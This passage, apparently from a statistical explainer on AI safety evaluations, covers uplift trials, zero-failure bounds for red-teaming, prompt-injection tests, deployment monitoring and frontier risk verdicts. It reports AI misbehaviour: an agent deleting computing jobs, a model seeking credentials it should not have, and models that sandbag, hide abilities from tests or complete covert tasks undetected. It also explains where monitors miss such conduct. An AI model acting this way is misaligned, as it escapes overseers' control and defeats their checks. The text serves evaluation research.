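Here s is the standard error of the category's own rate, and τ is the standard deviation of the true rates across categories. When a category has few observations, s is large and w is close to 0, so the estimate is pulled close to the average, an effect statisticians call shrinkage.

The invented chatbot from the first section has an average failure rate of 2%. In this example, the true rates of its categories typically differ from that average by about 2 points, and it now fails on 5 of 50 manipulation prompts, or 10%. The standard error is √(0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 50), or 4.2 points, so w is 4 ÷ (4 + 18) = 0.18. The partially pooled rate is 0.18 × 10% + 0.82 × 2%, or about 3.5%. If the chatbot had failed on 40 of 400 manipulation prompts, also 10%, w would be 0.64 and the estimate would be 7.1%.

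Shrinkage makes sense when the categories are alike. If most of them have true rates near 2%, a small category that shows 10% probably does so by chance, and lowering its estimate will usually make it more accurate. *HiBayES*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, recommends models of this kind, partly because a single attempt at a complex task can cost hundreds of dollars, which keeps samples small.

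The developer in the example had promised to delay release above 5%, and shrinkage has moved the manipulation estimate from 10% to below that threshold. The calculation assumes that the failure rate for manipulation comes from the same distribution as the rates for the other categories. If the chatbot really does fail on 10% of manipulation prompts, that assumption is wrong and the method has hidden the one category that needed attention. The 95% range of the partially pooled estimate, roughly 0% to 7%, would then exclude the true rate. Partial pooling improves the average accuracy of all the estimates, but a safety decision may depend on a single exception. A developer who uses it should therefore print the unpooled count next to the pooled figure.

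### What the pooled estimates added

Hong and colleagues applied partial pooling to the effect of AI on each task. Their model also included a term for each person's skill, because someone who is good at one laboratory task tends to be good at others. The analysis was post hoc, meaning they chose it after seeing the results. It produced two main estimates, each with a 95% credible interval. This is a range that contains the true value with 95% probability if the model and its starting assumptions are right.

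| Estimate | Risk ratio | 95% interval | Probability that AI helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core tasks, observed | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 | not calculated |
| Core tasks, partially pooled | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 | 78% |
| A "typical" task of this kind | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 | 86% |

The estimate for the core sequence went from a reduction to an increase because the model drew on the tasks where the AI group had done better. The lower end of the interval rose from 0.24 to 0.69, so a large harmful effect on performance now looks unlikely, but the upper end barely moved. The pooling does little to show whether AI could double a novice's chance of success, since all three intervals include 2.

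In its public summary, Active Site reports the 5% and 7% success rates and then gives a "best estimate" of between 0.69 and 2.4 times for the average novice. Active Site does not say there that this pooled range comes from a post-hoc model instead of the preregistered comparison.

The case for pooling these tasks is not strong. The researchers compared four models by how well each predicted held-out results, where a higher score is better. The pooled model they chose scored −309.0, and one that treated the effects on the tasks as unrelated scored −310.8, so the data give little basis for choosing between pooling and not pooling. The two models that ignored individual skill did far worse, at about −363 and −365. All four gave broadly similar overall estimates but differed on individual tasks. Five tasks also provide little information about how much the true effects vary, so the estimate of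 that variation depends partly on the model's starting assumptions.

There is also reason to think that the tasks differ in kind. The team found in the chat records that the models gave participants usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents for molecular cloning. A model that fixed those errors could help a great deal with cloning and very little with anything else. If AI had tripled success at one task and done nothing for the other four, partial pooling would have lowered the estimate for that task and raised the others, which could have looked like a modest benefit on every task.

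The team also looked at partial progress by dividing the last four tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of them. These steps are not independent evidence, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones and, as in OpenAI's trial, the same people worked on every task. A model that used the furthest step each person reached on a task estimated an 81% to 96% probability that AI helped, depending on the task. This is better evidence of some benefit than the final success rates, though it concerns progress toward the goal and not whether people reach it.

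### Subgroups in one task only

The researchers also examined whether AI helped some people more than others, but they could do this only for cell culture, because too few people had succeeded at the later tasks. They reported that the analyses "identified no subgroups showing substantially different treatment effects". This is accurate, but a reader could easily take it to mean that AI helps all novices about equally in every task.

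The intervals do not support that reading even for cell culture. The researchers measured AI's effect as an odds ratio, which compares the odds of success with and without AI. The estimated odds ratio was 43% smaller for each standard deviation of extra experience with AI models (interval from 72% smaller to 16% larger) and 32% smaller for each standard deviation of extra biology experience (66% smaller to 36% larger). These data are compatible with AI helping the least experienced people far more than the rest.

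One result is an example of the mistake Greenland and colleagues warned about, treating similar effects as different because only one is statistically significant. People who scored higher on a test of nonverbal reasoning were more likely to succeed at cell culture. The association was significant in the internet group (odds ratio 1.95, P = 0.020) but not in the AI group (1.84, P = 0.075). When the researchers directly tested whether the association differed between the groups, they found almost no difference (P = 0.90), though with a wide interval.

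The trial provides no evidence about experts, because it excluded anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review from September 2026, suggests that uplift may depend on how much users already know, but this trial could not test that across a wide range of skill.

### A ten-person trial and a computer-based one

At Los Alamos National Laboratory, Romero-Severson and colleagues ran a much smaller trial, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*. Ten employees without laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a protein, five using only the internet and five also using ChatGPT o1. Three in the AI group and one in the internet group finished on the first attempt. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three, a difference of 20 percentage points with an interval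 from about −31 to +60. The individual results show that a final chemical test confirmed the protein for only three of the four in the AI group and two of the three in the internet group.

Once three of the five people in the internet group had succeeded, no result in the AI group could have been statistically significant, since even five successes out of five would have given a one-sided P value of 0.22. Romero-Severson and colleagues recognized that the task was too easy and that they had made it even easier by helping people who got stuck. They recommend tasks that almost nobody can complete without AI. Such tasks work if AI has a large effect, but if the effect is moderate, hardly anyone succeeds in either group, as happened to Hong and colleagues.

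More radically, the researchers propose giving up hypothesis tests in such studies and recording in detail where people go wrong. They noticed, for example, that an earlier version of ChatGPT told volunteers to press red buttons that did not exist. Such observations help explain how uplift works and where developers could limit it, but they cannot measure its size, which a developer needs to know before deciding on a release. The researchers correctly write that their results are consistent with uplift, but the results are equally consistent with no uplift.

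A computer-based trial had a much clearer outcome. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight benchmarks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four benchmarks with an expert comparison, they also outscored experts who had only the internet.

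The trial reached a firm result with far fewer people partly because the effect was large and each person could answer many questions. Ten people without a science background supplied the answers for six of the benchmarks, alternating between working with and without AI. This design removes differences in ability between the groups but leaves some doubt about how well the result applies to other novices. A few participants also found published benchmark questions online, so Zhang and colleagues stopped collecting data on one benchmark early.

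Answering a question about a procedure is a different skill from carrying it out, and AI may help much more with the first, so neither the computer-based result nor the laboratory one should be treated as correcting the other. In Hong and colleagues' trial, both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) calls the evidence on uplift in laboratory tasks "mixed", which suggests that trials contradict each other, but the two laboratory trials described here do not. Although their estimates point in opposite directions, each interval includes both no effect and a considerable benefit.

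### The trial in Google's Gemini 3 Pro report

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) cited preliminary results from the larger trial three months before its results were public. The report describes a randomized trial by Panoplia Laboratories in which novices used AI models including Gemini 2.5 Pro. Panoplia Laboratories is the former name of Active Site, according to a post by Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, for the AI evaluation organization METR (2026). The funding also matches, since Google names the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, as a co-funder, and Hong and colleagues list it among their supporters.

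Google DeepMind describes the preliminary results as "a useful signal" but gives no success rates, number of participants or interval. It lists "an external uplift trial" among the sources that "do not show evidence" that Gemini 3 Pro would give a poorly or moderately resourced attacker enough help to cause severe harm. The company also based its verdict on expert red-teaming and written questions, and it states that the trial used an earlier Gemini model.

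That wording would have been equally true of a trial with ten people. Righetti considers the trial very informative but warns that such studies may underestimate what models can do in practice, because many participants are slow to learn how to use them. In this trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the models to examine. Google's readers could not weigh any of this in November 2025 because the counts of four and five successes appeared only in February 2026.

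## A red-team run with no harmful outputs: what zero shows

Hong and colleagues had nine successes to analyze, but the count is often zero in red-teaming, where testers deliberately try to get harmful output from a model. Even then, anyone who knows the number of prompts can calculate an upper bound on the harm rate.

### The rule of three

If a model gives harmful output on a share p of prompts, the chance that n independent prompts all pass is (1 − p)^n, as in the Swahili example. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

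(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Hanley and Lippman-Hand described this "rule of three" in a 1983 medical article, *If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?* By this rule, 100 operations without a death are compatible with a death rate of up to about 3%.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the rule to AI safety tests. AdvBench, a widely used benchmark, contains 520 harmful requests. A model that gives no harmful answers to them could still have a true rate of harmful answers of up to 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. If users sent it a million similar requests, it could give up to 5,700 harmful answers.

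This bound is one-sided, so the whole 5% chance of error is the chance that the true rate is above it. The intervals in the first section are two-sided and allow 2.5% on each side. With that convention, the upper bound for zero harms in 520 prompts is 0.71%, so a report should state which kind of bound it uses.

### Strong evidence for common harms, weak for rare ones

Kaur calculates how often a model with a given true harm rate would get through a test without a single harmful output.

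| True harm rate | 250 prompts | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 0.5% | <0.1% | <0.1% | <0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | <0.1% | <0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | <0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

With 520 prompts, a model that fails 1 time in 100 would be very unlikely to produce a clean run, but a model that fails 1 time in 1,000 would produce one 59.4% of the time.

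Kaur measures the strength of the evidence by comparing a model at a given harm rate with a model at half that rate, because developers most commonly claim a 50% reduction. The next table shows how many clean prompts a developer needs for each strength of claim. Its first, third and fourth rows use the likelihood ratio from the first section.

| What the clean run shows | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
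|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is 2 times as likely from the safer model | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| A model at this rate would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| It is 10 times as likely from the safer model | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| It is 100 times as likely from the safer model | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

Nobody knows the true rate before the test, so the column headings are best read as the rates a developer wants to rule out. The number of clean prompts required also depends on the comparison. Compared with a model that never fails, a tenfold ratio at 1 in 100 takes 230 clean prompts instead of 458.

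The strength of evidence a regulator needs depends on how bad a mistake would be. If the regulator starts at even odds and considers releasing a dangerous model 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, it should require a ratio of at least 100. That takes 915 clean prompts if the threshold is 1 in 100, which is feasible, and 92,097 if it is 1 in 10,000. The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 items.

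Kaur concludes that existing benchmarks are adequate for common harms but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones. With at most 100,000 prompts, they cannot establish even a twofold ratio for harm rates below about 1.4 in 100,000. For harms that may be this rare, Kaur wants developers to stop building larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

Kaur found that with 520 prompts and a rate of 1 in 100, a clean run is 1.4 times as informative as a run with one harmful output. This does not mean that a clean run could cancel out a failure, because at that rate both results favor the safer model. A model that fails 1 time in 100 should produce about five failures in 520 prompts, and the safer model two or three, so a single failure is also evidence for the safer model, though weaker. Below a rate of about 1 in 375, one failure favors the more dangerous model, and below about 1 in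 750 it is stronger evidence than a clean run. A failure that testers can reproduce also proves that the model is capable of the harm, and no number of clean prompts can disprove that.

### What the calculation assumes

The calculation covers only prompts like those in the test. If real users ask different things, a result of zero in the test gives no upper bound on the rate of harmful outputs in use. Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. On a word-based measure, the benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to one another but 0.057 to the real queries. But most of those queries were ordinary, so the comparison does not show how closely the benchmarks resemble requests from people who intend harm.

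In Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, a zero from one set of training environments did not hold across the full mix, so reporting it alone would have been accurate but badly misleading. During training, an automated classifier looked for episodes in which Mythos 5.1 used or searched for credentials it should not have had. It flagged none in a fixed set of older environments, but it flagged 0.43% of episodes across the full training mix, which included newer environments.

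The harm rate also depends on who or what scores the answers. A stricter judge counts more borderline answers as harmful, which raises the rate and makes the harm easier to detect with a given number of prompts. Kaur acknowledges that published harm rates for leading models are scarce, so the rates in the tables are assumptions. Kaur also notes that the eight suites measure different things. One tests whether models refuse harmless requests, and another uses multiple-choice questions.

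### Testing that a capability is absent

An ordinary significance test cannot show that a model lacks an ability, so Bukkapatnam and Karuturi (2026), in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, reverse the test. They start by assuming that the model's success rate is at or above a safety threshold, and conclude that it is lower only if there are too few successes to fit that assumption.

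When no attack succeeds, the rule of three applies again. A tester needs at least 299 trials without a success to conclude that the rate is below 1%, and at least 2,995 to conclude that it is below 0.1%. A larger test can allow a few successes. For the 1% threshold, 473 trials with at most one success are enough, as are 628 with at most two.

A model with a true attack success rate of 0.5% is below the 1% threshold, but it has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 trials without a successful attack. The test therefore has 22% power to show that this model is below the threshold. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published data and found that several widely cited evaluations had too little power to support their negative findings, given the thresholds that the accompanying policy claims implied.

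They also propose using a sequential test to reduce the number of trials. The tester recalculates the evidence after each trial and stops once it crosses a limit set in advance. The limits account for the repeated checks, so the tester cannot get a favorable result simply by stopping at a lucky moment. When the capability is absent, this procedure needs up to 40% fewer trials on average.

For tests of several capabilities at once, they recommend corrections such as Bonferroni's. Here the correction makes it harder to show safety, because it guards against wrongly concluding that a model is safe, whereas in OpenAI's GPT-4 biology trial it made it harder to show danger. With ten capabilities, each would need 528 trials with no harmful outputs, instead of 299, to rule out a rate of 1%.

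### Related prompts

The rule of three, like the intervals in the first section, assumes independent prompts, but benchmark writers often produce many from one template or reword the same request. A standard formula estimates the effective sample size:

effective sample size = n ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

Here m is the average number of prompts in a group, and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group, which is 0 if the results are unrelated and 1 if they always match. The same formula gave the figure of 42 independent answers for OpenAI's biology trial.

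If AdvBench's 520 prompts came in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, they would provide about as much information as 274 independent prompts. The upper bound on the failure rate after a run with no harmful outputs would then rise from 0.57% to about 1.1%. Kaur warns that using an effective sample size in the rule of three is only an approximation. Under the same assumptions, a beta-binomial model, which lets the failure rate vary between groups, gives an upper bound of about 0.8%.

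Kaur examines an older example of the problem, Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2. Anthropic tested 328 prompts and found four for which Claude 2 gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. If the prompts were independent, the 95% interval for the share of such prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not publish how many were harmful. The rate per response matters more because responses are what users receive. If the other 324 prompts produced no harmful responses, the total was between 4 and 20, or 0.24% to 1.2% of responses. Anthropic reported that one of the four prompts caused problems in about half of its responses, so sampling only one response per prompt could easily have missed it.

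The 2026 card has a similar ambiguity in a test of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads. Anthropic ran ten attempts in each of 110 web-browsing scenarios, and none succeeded against Fable 5.1 with the company's strongest safeguards. The upper bound on the attack success rate would be 0.27% if all 1,100 attempts were independent, but 2.7% if the ten attempts in each scenario always succeeded or failed together.

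The attempts were clearly related. With the safeguards off, 29 succeeded, all in ten scenarios, whereas independent successes would have been spread over about 26 scenarios. The better bound is therefore between 0.27% and 2.7%, and it applies only to this set of attacks. Anthropic had developed them against an older model, Opus 4.7, and someone attacking Fable 5.1 could tailor new ones to it.

### Adaptive attempts and positive controls

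Expert red-teamers try something, study the answer and adjust. Kaur argues that an expert who makes 100 attempts in this way has completed only one trial, a campaign, because each attempt depends on the previous ones. If the expert's basic idea is wrong, all 100 may fail for the same reason. On this view, 100 failures don't justify the 3% upper bound on the success rate that the rule of three would give for independent attempts. A second trial would require a fresh start, for example by another person who knows nothing of the first campaign.

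Counted properly, a few campaigns say very little about how often campaigns succeed. One failure is compatible with a success rate of up to 95%, and five failures with a rate of up to 45%. But a campaign can still be much more informative than a prompt if it usually succeeds against dangerous models and rarely against acceptable ones. For n failed campaigns, the likelihood ratio in favor of safety is:

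likelihood ratio = [(1 − q₀) ÷ (1 − q₁)]^n

Here q₁ is the chance that a campaign succeeds against a dangerous model, and q₀ is its chance against an acceptable one. If these are 90% and 10%, a single failed campaign is 9 times as likely with an acceptable model as with a dangerous one. Kaur calculates that a fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts with no harmful outputs to provide the same evidence, if the dangerous model fails on 1 prompt in 1,000 and the acceptable one on 1 in 2,000.

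If the red team has a 90% chance of breaking a dangerous model and an 85% chance of breaking an acceptable one, one failed campaign gives a likelihood ratio of only 1.5 in favor of the model being acceptable, and five give 7.6. This red team is just as good at breaking dangerous models, but it also breaks most acceptable ones. A high attack success rate therefore does not by itself make a procedure good at telling safe models from dangerous ones.

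To estimate q₁, testers need a positive control, a model known to have the dangerous capability. Without one, a clean result could mean either that the model is safe or that the red team was not good enough. Kaur writes that developers routinely build such models but almost never publish how often their procedures succeed against them.

A control test also has a limited sample. If a red team succeeds in all ten of its campaigns against the control, its true chance of success could be as low as 74%, which would reduce the ratio of 9 above to about 3.5. The control may also be easier to catch than the model being tested. A procedure that works well on a control that hides nothing will fail on a model that recognizes the test and deliberately hides an ability.

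Anthropic's browsing test includes a rough positive control, since the company ran the same attacks without safeguards. They worked in ten of the 110 scenarios. The other 100 scenarios provide little evidence about whether the safeguards work, because the attacks failed there even without them. With safeguards on, no attack succeeded in those ten scenarios, which is still consistent with a safeguard failure rate of up to 26%. Tests of three other models provide further evidence, since only one attack succeeded across all three with the safeguards on.

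### Zero findings in deployment monitoring

Developers also search real use for misbehavior, usually with another AI model that reads transcripts. Such a detector misses some cases. If it catches a share s of them, the chance that a given transcript contains the behavior and the detector flags it is p × s. Putting this into the earlier equation gives:

(1 − ps)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/(ns)

If a perfect detector finds no harmful outputs in a million transcripts, the 95% upper bound on the rate of harmful transcripts is 3 per million. If the detector catches only one case in ten, the bound is 30 per million. We can't calculate a bound without a measurement of the share it catches.

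Anthropic reports that its monitoring of Fable 5.1 inside the company found no cases of sandbagging (deliberately performing badly on a test), openly malicious behavior, or long-running schemes to deceive people or escape oversight. A reader can't turn this into an upper bound on how often these behaviors occur, because the card doesn't give the number of completions (model outputs) that the monitors read or the share of each behavior that they catch.

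We can guess how many completions Anthropic monitored. It saw some erratic behaviors in less than 0.001% of them and describes at least four instances. If the percentage is flagged completions divided by monitored completions, Anthropic monitored more than 400,000. With a perfect detector, finding zero cases would then mean a rate below 7.5 per million completions. But long-term deception unfolds over many completions, so the relevant count is the number of whole tasks, which is also missing.

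The detection share is harder to guess and probably lowest for the most worrying behaviors. A deceptive model would try to avoid leaving the kind of obvious trace that a clumsy attempt to get around a permission check leaves. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights as Fable 5.1, was among its most capable models at completing covert side tasks without detection. Anthropic calls this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

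A positive control would help here too. Testers could add transcripts that contain known misbehavior and count how many the monitor flags. Anthropic has had people attack its monitoring system to look for weaknesses, but it clarified in the changelog of its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for an earlier model that this work covered one key component, not the full system. Such exercises reveal particular gaps, but the formula requires the share of cases the monitor detects for each behavior.

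A small random sample can estimate a rate well and still miss nearly every individual incident, so finding none doesn't show that none occurred. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary, Anthropic's monitors read all completions from some common agent tools but only small samples of other traffic. If monitors read a share c of the traffic and catch a share s of the incidents they read, zero detections is consistent with up to about 3/(cs) incidents, assuming each appears in a single transcript.

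| Share of traffic read | Possible incidents, perfect detector | Possible incidents, detector that catches half |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10 | 22 |
| 5% | 58 | 118 |
| 0.2% | 1,500 | 3,000 |
| 0.02% | 15,000 | 30,000 |

The shares in the table come from the blogger's summary. According to that summary, the cyber incidents that led to Anthropic's higher misalignment rating occurred in the traffic sampled at 0.2%. Some use was not monitored at all. In one case, an agent deleted many computing jobs, and Anthropic found out only because the jobs were gone. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes extending monitoring to most other internal use of AI agents, so the shares may have risen since.

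The same summary describes a much larger search that found no concerning misuse. For eleven months, about 50,000 outside data workers for Anthropic used its models without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology requests. The company later ran another classifier on the transcripts it had kept from some 133 million exchanges. Excluding red-teaming, this flagged 62 transcripts, none of which showed such misuse. Even if the company had kept every transcript, the strength of this result would depend on how many cases the classifier catches. If it catches half, up to four could have gone unnoticed, and if it catches one in ten, up to 28.

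### Forecasting rare behaviors from smaller samples

Anthropic acknowledges that some behaviors are so rare that no feasible number of test sessions could characterize them well. Several research groups have tried to address this problem by learning more from each prompt than whether a single answer was harmful.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the probability that each prompt produces the harmful behavior. Two prompts may both yield a refusal on the first try, even though one would produce harm once in 100 tries and the other once in a billion. The researchers rank the prompts by this probability and track how the highest value changes as the set grows. They found that its negative logarithm tends to shrink by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts.

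Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a 1 in 1,000,000 (10^-6) chance of producing harm, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 (10^-4) chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase in prompts, the worst of 10,000 will have a chance of about 1 in 460, and the worst of 100,000 about 1 in 60. A test of 1,000 prompts with one answer each would probably have found no harmful outputs.

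In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, the researchers used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result among 90,000. Of these forecasts, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close, and the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, while a simpler statistical method did so 72% of the time. A tenfold error is large, but such a forecast is still more useful than a count of zero harmful outputs.

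Jones and colleagues fit each forecast to only the ten highest probabilities, so a few unusual prompts can change it considerably. They tested extrapolations of up to three orders of magnitude, while deployed models receive billions of requests. They also assume that future prompts will resemble the test prompts, which may not hold when attackers adapt to the model. Most of their experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful text, which takes little compute but misses other wordings of the same information.

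Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use importance sampling to estimate the probability of a harmful answer with fewer samples. They build a deliberately less safe version of the model, collect its answers and weight each one. An answer that is 1,000 times as likely from the less safe version as from the original counts as one-thousandth of a case. The method can estimate harm probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, but it requires access to the model's internal workings, which outside testers of commercial models usually lack.

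Their results also show how much testing each prompt only once can miss. They sent 313 harmful requests to five small open models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when asked once, but to 74% at least once when asked 10,000 times. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. More sampling also changed which of two models looked safer. Harmless rewording of a request could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one wording may not apply to another.

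*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that outside testers can use because it needs only a model's answers. It splits a rare event into a series of more common ones. If one prompt in ten produces a mildly bad answer, one in ten of those prompts produces a worse one, and one in ten of those a severe one, the probability of a severe answer is 1 in 1,000. The researchers obtained estimates with as few as 200 evaluations, but only for excessively long or repetitive answers, which are easy to grade by severity. Deception may be harder to grade this way. The prompts also came from an artificial distribution, and the researchers caution that the probabilities do not estimate how often the behavior occurs in real use.

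Finding examples of rare behavior is still hard. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares methods for generating realistic transcripts in which a model misbehaves. No earlier training method did better than the simple baseline of collecting real examples by repeated sampling and then training the model on them. The baseline cannot start until someone has found a few examples, so it offers little help after a run that produced none.

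OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) addresses the mismatch between tests and use by having a new model answer messages from real conversations with earlier models and counting how often it misbehaves. The paper divides the problem into simulating enough conversations and detecting misbehavior in them with enough sensitivity, which correspond to n and s in the formula for monitoring. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, the researchers tested the approach on four models using about 1.3 million conversations. That is about 13 times the limit of 100,000 prompts in Kaur's calculation, so what counts as feasible depends on how cheaply a developer can generate and grade answers.

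For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their predictions before they saw data from real use. The simulation was more accurate than assuming the previous model's rate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where it had changed less. AlgeriaTech News reports that predictions were typically off by a factor of 1.5, and that the method cannot reliably find behaviors that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. In a service handling a billion messages a day, a behavior just below that limit would occur almost 5,000 times daily.

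## Frontier risk reports: "not reached", "cannot rule out" and "inconclusive"

Before releasing a model, a developer has to decide for each threat category whether the model is dangerous enough to need extra safeguards, and a bound on a failure rate doesn't settle that decision. The largest developers publish their decisions as short verdicts, in the system card or in a separate risk report. They often have little evidence, and two companies with similar evidence can reach different verdicts because they handle uncertainty differently.

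### Google's levels and alerts

Google DeepMind bases its verdicts on critical capability levels, or CCLs. A CCL is the lowest capability level at which a model without safeguards would pose a heightened risk of severe harm. A model reaches the CCL for cyber attacks if it can help attackers enough to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". The definition has no numerical threshold, so experts review the test results and judge whether the model has reached the level.

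The company also sets alert thresholds, which flag that a model might reach a CCL before the next full assessment. When a model crosses one, experts study how close it is to the CCL and the company prepares a response plan, which usually includes safeguards. But Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also allows the company to respond by changing the alert threshold, if it judges the risk acceptable and the model still far from the CCL. That can be reasonable when a test has turned out to be too easy, but a threshold the company can change after seeing the results offers less protection than one fixed in advance.

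If Google DeepMind can't rule out that a model has reached a Critical Capability Level (CCL), it designates the model "cannot rule out being at the CCL" and applies safeguards accordingly. Under this cautious rule, avoiding the label requires evidence that the model is below the CCL. Taken literally, the rule would therefore apply the label to a model that nobody had tested.

The next table combines this rule with the consequences in the 2026 framework.

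| Verdict | What follows |
|---|---|
| CCL not reached | The company considers the risk acceptable and can release the model |
| Alert threshold reached | Experts assess how close the model is, and the company prepares a response plan |
| Cannot rule out the CCL | The company applies safeguards |
| Misuse CCL reached | Before an outside release, the company needs safeguards, adequate security for the model's weights and an approved safety case (a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable) |

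### Five verdicts of "not reached"

In November 2025, Google DeepMind summarized its tests of Gemini 3 Pro in a five-row table, and every row ends with the verdict "CCL not reached".

| Threat category | Main result in the summary |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Accurate and occasionally actionable answers, but generally too little novelty or detail to help attackers much |
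| Cybersecurity | Solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in an older set and 0 of 13 in a new one; alert threshold reached |
| Harmful manipulation | More effective than a comparison without AI, but "no significant uplift versus prior models" |
| AI research | Total score substantially below the alert threshold |
| Misalignment (exploratory) | Solved 3 of 11 situational awareness challenges and 1 of 4 stealth challenges |

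The verdict on AI research has the best support. To reach the automation CCL, a model would have to replace any team at Google that works on improving AI, at about the same cost. Google tested Gemini 3 Pro on five research tasks that take a skilled person several hours each. These tasks are much narrower and easier than a team's whole job, so poor results on just five of them can be enough to conclude that a model is very unlikely to reach the CCL.

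The verdict on misalignment is harder to defend. Its first CCL is the point at which Google DeepMind "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control", so "not reached" implies that the company *can* rule this out. The company argues that to undermine control in this way, a model would need both situational awareness (understanding the setting it runs in) and stealth (getting around oversight). Gemini 3 Pro solved one of the four stealth challenges in the results, although the report's section on risk modeling mentions five. If the four are a sample of similar challenges, the 95% interval for the share it could solve runs from about 5% to 70%. Google DeepMind does call this category exploratory and sets no formal acceptance criteria for it.

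For chemical and biological risks, the company ran its full tests on an earlier version of the model. It then ran limited tests on the final version and found insufficient evidence that it needed to repeat the full set. This reverses the burden of proof, because an unclear result from the limited tests would have left the verdict unchanged.

### None of 13 cyber challenges

In the cyber tests, the model must break into simulated systems and retrieve a hidden "flag". Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hardest older challenges, up from 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models. It solved two of the 11 through unintended shortcuts, but Google DeepMind cautiously counted both because its experts thought the model could probably have solved them in the intended way. The resulting score put the model over the alert threshold. The company then tested it on 13 new challenges, each simulating a complete multi-stage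 attack. Gemini 3 Pro completed none, and the company wrote that these preliminary results "confirm" that the model is below the CCL.

With no successes in 13 challenges, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the model's success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/13), or about 21%. If the challenges were a random sample of realistic attacks, the model might still be able to complete one in five. A model that could complete half of such attacks would almost never fail all 13, but one that could complete 10% would fail them all about a quarter of the time. Occasional success may be enough for an attacker who can choose among many targets.

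The 21% is a share of challenges, not attempts. Google DeepMind makes between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge and counts it as solved if any attempt succeeds. Ten straight failures at a challenge are compatible with a success rate of up to 26% per attempt, and 200 straight failures with a rate of up to 1.5%.

More challenges would narrow the range but not fully answer the question. The CCL concerns how much a model helps attackers, but a model that completes three stages of a four-stage attack scores zero here, even though a skilled person could use it for those three stages and complete the fourth without it. The company also doesn't say how many solved challenges would mean the model had reached the CCL, so readers can't tell whether two successes out of 13 would have changed the verdict. It did keep its cyber safeguards in place because of the alert, so a mistaken verdict would do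 less harm.

### "No significant uplift" in manipulation

To test manipulation, Google DeepMind recruited 610 people in the UK through an online platform. Of these, 421 talked with a chatbot that had instructions to persuade them and a list of manipulative techniques it could use, while 189 read flashcards with common arguments. The researchers measured how far people's opinions moved and whether they were willing to sign a petition or donate to a cause.

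Both Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro had more influence than the flashcards on most measures, and the difference between the two models was not statistically significant. Google DeepMind charts the results but gives no odds ratios or confidence intervals in the text, so readers have to estimate how large a difference the study could have detected. The total of 610 suggests that the 421 people were split between the two models. If each model talked to about 210 people, and half of those who talked with the older model signed the petition, the study would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the newer model raised that share to about 64%. Even with 421 people per model, the smallest detectable increase would have been about 10 percentage points. Google DeepMind tested several versions of Gemini 3 Pro, which may have made the groups smaller.

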